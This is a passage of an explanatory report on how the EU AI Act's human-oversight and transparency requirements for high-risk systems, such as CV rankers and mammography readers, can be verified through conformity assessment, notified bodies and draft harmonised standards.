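# How human oversight and transparency can be verified in high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

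## What do the oversight and transparency duties require, of whom and from when?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It classifies AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, imposes few requirements on most systems, and places its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and Article 13 requires that the organisation using it can interpret its output.

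The Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as an employer or a hospital. The deployer assigns a person, here called the overseer, to watch, question, override or stop the system. An affected person is someone the system helps make decisions about, such as a job applicant or a patient.

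### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route is through the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and other goods. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if that product requires a third-party conformity assessment before sale.

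A mammography reader, software that checks breast X-rays for signs of cancer and reports to a radiologist, can meet both conditions as a medical device in its own right. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), devices in classes IIa, IIb and III must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the task, so AI systems in those classes are high-risk. The same guidance excludes devices that a hospital makes for its own use, because no notified body assesses them, so a reader built in-house is not high-risk even though a similar one sold by a company can be.

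The second route depends on the system's use. Annex III gives an exhaustive list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, credit, policing and employment. A CV-ranking system, which reads job applications and puts the candidates in order, falls under this route. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a nearly identical tool, which compares CVs with a job description or past hiring data and gives recruiters scores, categories such as "high fit" or a list of the top five candidates.

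Recruiters in that example can review and override the ranking, but the system is still high-risk because its scores are the main input to the decision. The Commission reasons that classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and that human involvement does not change this purpose. A provider therefore cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status.

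Article 6(3) provides four limited exemptions for Annex III systems. They cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect deviations from earlier decision patterns, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The work people do around a system can be evidence that its task is that limited. Converting CVs to a common file format would probably qualify, but scoring and ranking them would not. A system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their performance at work, cannot use any of the exemptions. The provider decides whether an exemption applies, documents the decision and registers the system. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale, can overrule that decision.

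In another of the European Commission's examples, a background-check tool sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk, and a caseworker is formally supposed to review each file. In practice, an employer with many applicants may drop those marked "high risk" before anyone opens their files. The Commission treats the tool as high-risk for that reason, so it accepts that a formal review step can have little effect.

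These guidelines are a draft dated 19 May 2026, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's article and so a weak source for this, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the European Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The draft covers only classification. The Commission has yet to publish its guidelines on how to comply with the requirements themselves, including Article 14.

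### Article 14: oversight as a property of the design

Paragraph 1 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, with suitable human-machine interface tools. The provider must therefore plan for oversight during design, perhaps years before a hospital, for example, has chosen the radiologists who will oversee the system.

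The aim of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. For example, the provider of a CV-ranking system may have tested it for bias and corrected what it found, but still be unable to rule out that the system marks down applicants who spent years caring for a relative. The recruiter overseeing the system has to deal with that remaining risk. An overseer therefore needs to judge well the cases that the system handles badly, and a high rate of agreement with the system in ordinary cases is poor evidence of that ability.

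The relevant risks are those that arise from the system's intended purpose or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider defines the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, which gives it considerable control over the conditions in which oversight has to work. The misuse clause limits that control. For example, if the instructions tell recruiters to read all four hundred CVs but the product shows them ten names at the top of the list, the provider can hardly argue that it was unforeseeable that they would read only those ten.

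Under paragraph 3 the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. They come in two forms, and the provider may rely on either or both:

- measures that the provider builds into the system before sale, where this is technically feasible, such as a screen that will not record a rejection until the recruiter has opened the CV;
- measures that the provider identifies and the deployer carries out, such as a hospital rule that the radiologist records a first opinion before seeing the software's marks.

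(The examples are illustrations; the Act gives none.) The second form matters for verification because a provider can leave much of the oversight to the deployer. Before sale, the provider can then show only that it has identified suitable measures, not that anyone will follow them.

Paragraph 4 turns to the overseers. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

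- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. A recruiter might need to know that the ranking is unreliable for foreign diplomas.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than it deserves. The paragraph singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, a description that fits the CV ranker and the mammography reader alike.
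- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist. If the reader gives a mammogram a score of 80, the radiologist has to know whether this means an 80% chance of cancer or merely an image more suspicious than four fifths of the rest.
- (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in its operation or stop it, through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

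An inspector can establish a fair part of (d) and (e) by looking at the product, since an override function is either there or missing, but the first three abilities concern what goes on in a person's head. Point (b) is also weaker than it may look, because it requires that overseers can stay aware of a tendency to over-rely on the system, and a radiologist may know all about automation bias and still defer to the software at the end of a long list of scans. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning and a page of training material satisfy the point. However, paragraph 1 requires that the system can be effectively overseen, and paragraph 4 exists "for the purpose of implementing" the earlier paragraphs. The five abilities are therefore means to effective oversight, and it is hard to describe a system as effectively overseen if its overseers have been warned but routinely accept its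 errors. No court has yet had to choose between these readings, and the duties do not yet apply.

A fifth paragraph adds, for remote biometric identification, that two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

### Article 13: transparency for the deployer

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The type and degree of transparency depend on what the provider and deployer need to meet their own obligations, so an explanation that helps a radiologist interpret a marked region of a scan may be useless to a recruiter. The article does not require providers to disclose a model's inner workings for their own sake, and it does not address the people affected by the system, such as job applicants or patients.

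Article 13 also requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. They must include the provider's identity and contact details, the system's intended purpose, and the levels of accuracy (including its metrics), robustness and cybersecurity that the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels. They must also cover the circumstances of use or foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks, any changes to the system that the provider had planned at the first conformity assessment, the computing resources and maintenance the system needs, and its expected lifetime. Finally, they must describe the human oversight measures, including the technical ones that help people interpret the output, and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect and read the system's logs.

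The instructions must also cover, "where applicable", the system's technical capacity to explain its output and information that helps deployers interpret that output. "When appropriate", they must cover the system's performance for specific persons or groups and its input and training data. A provider whose system has no explanation feature therefore does not breach this list by omitting that item, but it must still meet the general duty to ensure that deployers can interpret the output. Performance by sex or age seems appropriate to include for any CV-ranking system, but the Act leaves the initial judgement to the provider.

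The provider has to report how accurate the system is and describe the oversight measures, but no item on the list expressly requires a figure for how well people perform when using the system, such as how many of its mistakes they notice. A hospital could therefore receive complete instructions and still not know whether its radiologists will catch the cancers that the system misses.

### The deployer's part

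*Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. In the European Commission's text as it stood in May 2026, deployers must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. For example, a junior recruiter who needs a manager's signature to depart from the system's ranking lacks authority, however well trained. A recruiter who has that authority but must clear two hundred files by noon arguably lacks support.

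The article does not fix a number of files, a length of training or a qualification, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. The deployer controls staffing, workload and the pressure to agree with the machine, all of which can decide whether oversight works, while the provider controls the interface and the quality of the explanations. Either may meet its obligations on paper and blame the other when an error gets through. The European Commission notes that an employer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's obligations.

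Deployers must also monitor the system's operation, and they must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. To the extent that they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority.

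Deployers who are employers must also tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. When an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about individuals, the deployer must tell them that they are subject to it, so job applicants must be told about the CV ranker. This duty does not cover the mammography reader's patients, because that system is high-risk through Annex I. Article 86 separately creates a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions. Article 50 sets different duties from all of these. As the European Commission summarises it, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake, and providers must mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it.

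### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates, so the duties now apply to the CV-ranking system from 2 December 2027 and to the mammography reader from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated, gives missing standards as one reason for the delay, as the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates do not depend on the standards being ready and advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

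Many high-risk systems will stay outside the Act after the date its rules start to apply to them, some permanently, because a system that reaches the market before that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could buy a CV-ranking system in November 2027 and run it unaltered for a decade without Article 14 applying to it. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception. Their providers and deployers must comply even if the design does not change, by 2 August 2030 according to the European Commission.

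According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for company leaders, the amendment left the core requirements unchanged. However, some duties could still be limited for medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows a new Article 2(13) that allows limits on specific duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties are limited and for which systems. Until then, the maker of an AI mammography reader cannot be certain how much of Article 14 it will have to satisfy under the Act itself and how much under device law. Article 26 cannot be limited in this way, so the hospital will still have to assign competent overseers.

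### A result without a threshold

"Effectively overseen" describes a result that depends on people. Suppose a CV-ranking system wrongly places forty well-qualified applicants near the bottom of its list, and the recruiters who review the list catch ten of these errors. Article 14 sets no threshold for deciding whether ten is enough. It also does not address the opposite error, in which a recruiter overrides a correct ranking.

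This omission can reasonably be defended, because paragraph 3 ties the measures to risk, autonomy and context, and a single pass mark would suit neither recruiters nor radiologists. But someone must then choose a mark for each system, and for the CV ranker that is first the company selling it. The European Commission comes closest to describing good review in a passage on one of the exemptions from high-risk status. There, human review has to be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the reviewer must weigh the system's result together with the elements of the original assessment. This helps clarify what a reviewer should do but provides no way to measure how often a reviewer succeeds.

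Verifying oversight and transparency is a matter of assurance, which means giving other people good grounds to believe a claim about a system. The evidence can come from controls or tests. A control is a procedure, document or safeguard, such as an override button, a training record or the page on automation bias in the instructions, and an assessor checks that it exists. A test measures what happens under set conditions, for example by giving radiologists a batch of mammograms in which the software is known to have missed some cancers and counting how many they find. Controls are easy to inspect, and most can be in place before the first sale. A test needs overseers, cases with known answers and a pass mark set in advance, none of which Article 14 provides.

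## Who checks a high-risk system before it is sold, and what do they examine?

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, a conformity assessment must show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those of Articles 13 and 14. The provider of the CV-ranking system carries out this assessment alone, but the manufacturer of the mammography reader needs the approval of a notified body.

### Which procedure applies

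Article 43 assigns each kind of high-risk system to a procedure. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended part of that article in July 2026. The table shows the assignments as amended.

| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as CV ranking and credit scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
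| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | The provider or a notified body |
| All other biometric systems in point 1 | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Products in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, plus most of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |
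| Products in Annex I, Section B, such as cars and, since July 2026, machinery | The procedure in the product's own law; Article 43 does not apply | Depends on that law |

Harmonised standards are European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, and common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission can adopt when such standards are missing. These standards and specifications determine whether the provider of a biometric system may assess its own system. The provider must go to a notified body if it has applied only part of the relevant standard, or if neither standards nor specifications exist.

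A provider that follows Annex VII can normally choose its notified body. But if the system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. That authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions, and usually the national data protection authority for the others. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, this exception covers only assessments under Annex VII. On that wording, a provider that has fully applied the standards can choose internal control instead, even for a system that police will use to identify people in a crowd.

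Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has supervised most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it and delegates the work to a notified body, at the provider's expense. This change does not require third-party assessment for new kinds of system. If the developer of a large language model sold a CV ranker built on it, the AI Office would supervise the product, but the developer would still carry out the conformity assessment itself.

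Some systems fit two rows of the table. For example, software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first could be both a medical device and an Annex III system. Under the amendment, the product's own law takes precedence, so a notified body would normally assess that software.

### Internal control: the CV-ranking system

Annex VI has three steps.

First, the provider verifies that its quality management system (its documented procedures for design, testing, monitoring and correction) complies with Article 17. The employee who does the check could learn whether anyone is responsible for testing the ranking screen with recruiters, whether customers' complaints reach the designers, and who has the authority to delay a release. Article 17 requires procedures for testing but does not specify a test of the people who oversee the system, so a company that has only measured the accuracy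 of its rankings could plausibly pass this step.

Second, the provider examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements. Under Annex IV, this file must include, among other things, the instructions for use, a basic description of the user interface, signed test reports and an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. Most of the evidence on Articles 13 and 14 should be in this file. The employee can compare the instructions with the test reports and may notice, for example, that the ranking performs badly on foreign diplomas but the instructions never mention it. However, the provider has to assess which oversight measures are needed, which is much easier than showing that they work. A paragraph explaining that recruiters can reorder the list, with a screenshot of the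 button, would partly satisfy this requirement.

Third, the provider checks that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with the documentation. If the documentation describes a trial with recruiters, someone should ask to see the results at this stage.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking to show that the system meets the requirements, and registers the system. The provider does not have to send the assessment to anyone for approval, but a market surveillance authority can ask for the documentation later.

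Under internal control, the company has its data, model and designers to hand, and it probably knows several recruiters who would take part in a trial. It could therefore test oversight more thoroughly than an outside assessor who visits for a few days. But Annex VI does not require such a test, and it does not require the checkers to be independent of the people who built the system. If the company did run a trial, it would judge the result itself, perhaps with a launch date already announced.

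The 2026 amendment allows small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, to submit the technical documentation in a simplified form that the European Commission will draw up. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may also simplify some elements of the quality management system. The requirements for the AI system itself stay the same, but how much evidence on oversight the simplified documentation includes will depend on the Commission's form.

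A conformity assessment can also go out of date. Under Article 43(4), a provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the CV company removed a screen that made recruiters open each CV before rejecting it, the change should count, because the screen was one of its oversight measures. Changes that come from the system learning from recruiters' choices do not count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Under internal control, the provider is again the first to decide which changes are substantial.

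### Annex VII: what a notified body can examine

Annex VII describes an assessment by an outside body. Within the Act's own list of uses, this assessment applies only to biometric systems. Since the 2026 amendment, most of it also applies to medical devices, so the mammography reader can serve as the example.

Under point 3, the notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17. It receives the documented procedures and the technical documentation for each AI system they cover, and the manufacturer must report any changes it later plans to make to them. The body could learn the same things as the CV company's employee, such as whether the manufacturer has a procedure for trying out the software with radiologists, but unlike the employee, it has no stake in the launch date.

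Point 4 concerns the AI system itself. The notified body examines the technical documentation and then has several further powers, which matter more for oversight than their dry wording suggests:

- **Data (point 4.3).** Where relevant to its task, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It could discover that the test set contained few women with dense breast tissue, in which tumours are harder to see. The radiologist would need to know about that weakness, and the body could check whether the instructions for use mention it.
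- **Tests (point 4.4).** The body can require further evidence or further tests from the manufacturer. If it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
- **The model (point 4.5).** As a last resort, when other reasonable means have failed, the body can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model and its parameters. With this access it could examine whether the region that the reader marks on a scan is the region that actually determined its score.

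If the system fails because of its training data, the manufacturer has to retrain it before applying again.

Point 4.4 is the strongest of these powers for checking human oversight under Article 14. The tests are meant to assess conformity with all the requirements, including effective oversight, so a notified body could ask the manufacturer to test how many of the software's known misses radiologists catch. But the Act does not oblige it to ask for this. Another body could accept a description of the override function and the training material, and Annex VII would provide no clear basis for faulting it. The outcome may depend on whether the body's staff think oversight can be tested.

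Article 31, which sets the requirements for notified bodies, does not mention expertise in how people use machines. It requires independence from the provider and its competitors, forbids consultancy work that could compromise that independence, and requires permanent access to staff who know about AI, data and the Act's requirements. The European Union's amendment added a list of codes that define what each body is competent to assess, covering product laws, kinds of biometric system, and technologies such as image processing or generative AI. A body assessing a system that reads medical images would need the codes for medical devices and for images, but no code covers competence in testing human oversight.

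Point 5 covers surveillance after approval. The notified body periodically audits the manufacturer to check that it still follows its quality management system, and may retest the AI system during these audits. The manufacturer must let the body into the premises where it designs, develops and tests the system. This access does not extend to the hospital, so the auditor would not see radiologists using the system on a busy day. It would see what the manufacturer has obtained from hospitals through post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of data on how the system performs after sale. If the manufacturer never asks how often radiologists accept a wrong result, the auditor will have little evidence on this, but can ask why the manufacturer did not collect it.

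Certificates last at most five years for Annex I products and four for Annex III systems, and any extension requires a reassessment. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets.

### The product without the organisation, and the reverse

The rules for Annex I products were less complete until 2026. EU product laws draw most of their procedures from a common set of eight modules, lettered A to H. A notified body examines a type of product in Module B, verifies an individual unit in Module G, and approves the manufacturer's quality system in Module H. Annex VII largely corresponds to H1, a variant of Module H that adds an examination of the design.

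*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps which modules apply to which products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, and finds that Annex VII's combination of checks is rare in those laws. Modules B, C, F and G do not require audits or surveillance of the quality system, so an assessor using them could approve a product without examining the organisation that made it. All four authors work at the German Accreditation Body, though the article does not necessarily reflect its views.

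Jacobs and colleagues argue that this is a particular problem for AI. If a system's behaviour is hard to predict, or changes as it learns, a single inspection cannot show whether it meets the requirements. Much then depends on how the organisation handles unexpected behaviour, and an assessor can only find out over time whether the organisation follows its own procedures. The argument seems at least as strong for human oversight. Radiologists may check the system's results carefully in the first month and much less carefully after a year of few errors. A test before sale would not reveal this, but a manufacturer with good procedures might notice it.

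The original Article 43(3) added Annex VII's examination of the documentation, including its powers over data, tests and model access, to the product laws' own procedures, but not Annex VII's assessment of the quality management system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to require that assessment but delete the provisions on data, tests and model access. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that this would have replaced one gap with another, because an assessor could have approved the organisation behind a Module H product without testing the AI system at all. They concluded that an assessment has to cover both the organisation and the AI system.

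The adopted text covers both. The amended Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system and applies points 3 and 5 of Annex VII, which cover that system and its surveillance. It also keeps points 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 and the rule on retraining. The recitals describe the change as "a technical correction", but this understates its effect. For products that go to a notified body under Section A, it closes both sides of the main gap that the article identified.

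Another of the article's criticisms still holds after the amendment. Under internal control, the provider assesses its quality management system once, and Annex VI has no equivalent of the periodic audits in point 5. The CV company has to maintain its procedures after the sale, but no outsider has to check regularly whether it does. Jacobs and colleagues establish this difference by comparing legal procedures. They did not study how often audits find problems that product tests miss, so their analysis cannot show how much the lack of periodic audits reduces safety.

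### Medical devices and machinery after the amendment

Medical devices stayed in Section A. According to joint guidance from MDCG and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, the AI Act does not change a device's class under medical-device law. Under this guidance, manufacturers can include the Act's requirements in their existing quality management system, technical documentation and conformity assessment, provided they fully cover both sets of requirements, and the same notified body can assess both together. The manufacturer of the mammography reader would therefore expect one assessment with additional questions about AI.

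For devices in classes IIb and III, the device regulation still lets that manufacturer choose either an assessment of its quality system and technical documentation or an examination of the device type combined with product verification, as the tables by Jacobs and colleagues show. The choice matters less for the AI requirements under the new Article 43(3), because the notified body must assess the quality management system and has its testing powers in either case.

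AI in most custom-made medical devices falls outside the Act's high-risk rules, because these devices do not need a third-party assessment even if they belong to a high-risk class. Jacobs and colleagues consider this gap probably unintended and say it should be corrected urgently. The amended provisions on classification and conformity assessment do not correct it.

The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Articles 13, 14 and 43 no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including oversight and transparency, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

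Article 43 is missing from that list. A manufacturer of machinery with a self-learning safety function will still need a notified body under the machinery regulation, but it can choose Modules B and C together, Module G, or Module H. The new Article 43(3) applies to none of them. The gap the amendment closed for medical devices could therefore remain open for machines, unless the Commission finds another way to close it. The manufacturer will probably have to maintain a quality management system for AI, but under some modules nobody outside the company would have to audit it.

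High-risk status does not guarantee an outside check, even within Section A. Some product laws let manufacturers, such as toy makers, assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The European Union's amendment confirms that they keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI. To use it, they must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the content of those standards will determine what they have to show about oversight.

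### The supply of notified bodies

A company that wants to become a notified body under the Act applies to its country's notifying authority, often with a certificate from the national accreditation body to prove its competence. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if there is a certificate and two months if there is not. The Commission must publish a list of the bodies that complete this process.

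In mid-2026 there were probably no such bodies, or almost none. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote in its comments on the political agreement of May 2026 that designation procedures could begin only after the EU and its member states had adopted implementing acts. It thought this might happen in early 2027. If so, no medical-device body could yet have been designated under the AI Act. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*, a news item and a weak source, reports that the testing company DEKRA was the first body accredited to audit biometric systems under the Act. Accreditation is only a step towards designation.

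The European Union's amendment cites delays in setting up the authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks national implementation, was still collecting information on the authorities.

For medical devices, notified bodies designated under device law may temporarily assess the AI requirements as well, provided that their existing designation covered certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If so, it would end about six months before the Act's duties begin to apply to the mammography reader. The article itself sets only the application deadline, and it is unclear what a body may do if it has applied in time but is still waiting for a decision.

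Team-NB warned that less than two years would remain to designate the notified bodies and then assess the devices. Its members have an interest in a quick and simple procedure. But if they are even roughly right, notified bodies will do the first assessments under time pressure, and one with a queue of manufacturers may be reluctant to ask for a new study with radiologists.

### Self-assessment or an outside check

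The shortage of assessors is the best argument for internal control. If every Annex III system needed a notified body in December 2027, many could not get an assessment in time. The legislators also limited outside assessment for an initial phase because, according to recital 125, professional certifiers are experienced in product safety and Annex III systems carry different risks. For example, an inspector who tests lifts may not know how to judge whether a recruiter can spot an unfair ranking.

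Another argument is that an outside assessment means fees, delays and staff time, which will burden a start-up with one product more than a large software company. Neither the amendment nor Jacobs and colleagues estimate the cost difference between the two routes, so it is hard to say how much weight this argument deserves.

Defenders of self-assessment can also point to legal liability. As Jacobs and colleagues note, the CE marking does not protect a provider from product liability, whether or not a notified body was involved. A company that might have to pay for the harm its system causes has a reason to check it properly. This argument is plausible for the mammography reader, since a patient whose cancer the system missed has suffered a physical injury and may sue. It is much less convincing for the CV ranker, which is also the system with no outside assessor. The EU's product liability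 directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and an applicant who never got an interview has suffered none of these. She may have a claim under discrimination law, but she would first have to suspect that the ranking was at fault.

However, a provider that checks its own system has a conflict of interest. Article 14 sets no pass mark, so even a provider acting in good faith could persuade itself that a weak result is acceptable. If an outsider did the check, the provider would at least have to persuade them too.

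Notified bodies also face such pressures. Jacobs and colleagues mention earlier criticism that these assessors are private bodies under contract to the companies they assess, and a manufacturer can usually choose among them. Outside assessment does not guarantee a better kind of evidence, because a notified body may review only the documents an internal assessor would. It does add a second reader, repeated audits and the power to demand tests. The power to demand tests is probably the most useful of these for oversight, but it does little if the notified body does not use it.

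Article 43(6) allows the European Commission to bring the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III under all or part of the notified-body assessment in Annex VII, without a new law. The Commission must consider how effective internal control has been at preventing or minimising risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It can estimate capacity by counting the bodies and their staff. To judge effectiveness for CV-ranking systems, it would need to know how often recruiters catch the errors of systems that passed internal control, but Annex VI does not require providers to measure this.

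## What do European standards and official guides ask a provider to show?

The Act requires effective oversight but does not specify how a provider should demonstrate it. European standards bodies are writing standards to supply the detail, and Spain's AI supervisor has published a guide for providers to use in the meantime.

### From a legal requirement to a checkable clause

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated the results a product must achieve and left the technical details to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission, the procedure starts when it sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC are drafting the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies collect public comments on each draft at a stage called the enquiry, and the members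 of CEN and CENELEC vote. The Commission then assesses the finished standard and cites it in the Official Journal if it reflects the law well enough.

A good standard turns a broad requirement into something an assessor can check. For example, Article 14 requires that an overseer can override the system's output. A hypothetical clause would require the CV ranker's screen to let a recruiter restore a rejected candidate, and the system to record the change. An assessor could test this in five minutes. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

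Effectiveness is harder to specify in a standard. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a standard may not be able to list the right oversight measures for every system, but it should set requirements for how providers select, implement and test them. The brief says the standard should also define criteria for testing whether the measures reduce risk, with people taking part where necessary.

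The Commission will assess the standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Tests must be reproducible and must show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A standard can therefore readily require software to hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion, but it can hardly require a hospital to employ enough radiologists. Tests involving people are also hard to reproduce, since the same recruiters may catch twelve planted errors on Monday and eight on Friday. A standard would at least have to specify the kind of cases, the number of overseers and the time they get.

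A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system's conformity has to disprove it. This is a considerable advantage for the company selling the CV ranker, which would otherwise have to defend its own idea of effective oversight.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements listed in the standard's annex, and an authority can rebut it, for instance with evidence that recruiters overlook nearly all of the system's errors. It applies only if the provider followed the standard, and under internal control the provider judges this itself. The presumption concerns the provider's system, so a hospital cannot use it to show that its radiologists have enough time for oversight.

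### If the standards are late

In February 2026, the European Commission had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the draft on logging, gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for its enquiry and 28 May 2026 as the actual date. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found faults in their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21 has since received a new calendar with strict deadlines for dealing with comments.

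Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can instead adopt common specifications, which create the same presumption, if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards deal inadequately with fundamental rights. The Commission wrote in February that it was not planning to do so "at this stage", but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. The CV company could learn from such guidance what the Commission expects, but it would still bear the burden of proof.

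### The standard on human oversight

JTC 21 originally planned to cover human oversight in a broader standard. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, listed logging, transparency and human oversight in the scope of prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), but the draft that went to enquiry in May 2026 covers only logging. In March, ISS had registered a new project, prEN 18229-3, for transparency and human oversight (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The committee later separated those two subjects. Transparency is now in prEN 18229-2, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of StandICT.eu, an EU initiative that supports standards experts, which leaves only human oversight in prEN 18229-3.

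The draft standard on oversight reached its enquiry in the summer of 2026. BSI published the British version, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment on 30 July. DIN published the German version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October. JTC 21 still has to deal with the comments, the members have to vote, and the Commission has to assess the result. They have just under fourteen months between the German deadline and the start of the duties for the CV-ranking system.

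DIN sells the draft but publishes its table of contents for free. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not how strict its clauses are. The heading "Overload and conflict" could apply to a radiologist with too many scans to read. Others divide oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The headings also list conditions for leaving a measure to the deployer and "limitations on residual risk". If those limitations are strict, the manufacturer of the mammography reader could not rely on a hospital rule to compensate for a badly designed screen.

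The heading closest to a test of oversight is 5.5.2, "Testing for automation bias". Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of this bias, but a clause on testing could require more. The clause must be short, however, because the clauses before and after it, on awareness and on interpreting outputs, start on the same page. This leaves little room for details such as the number of cases, the kind of overseers or a pass mark, though the draft could refer to another document for them.

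The draft spends about three pages on remote biometric identification, with headings on the independence and competence of the people who check a match. The competence requirements may cause difficulties when the Commission applies its checklist. The draft also lists controls for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state.

### Risk management, logs and quality management

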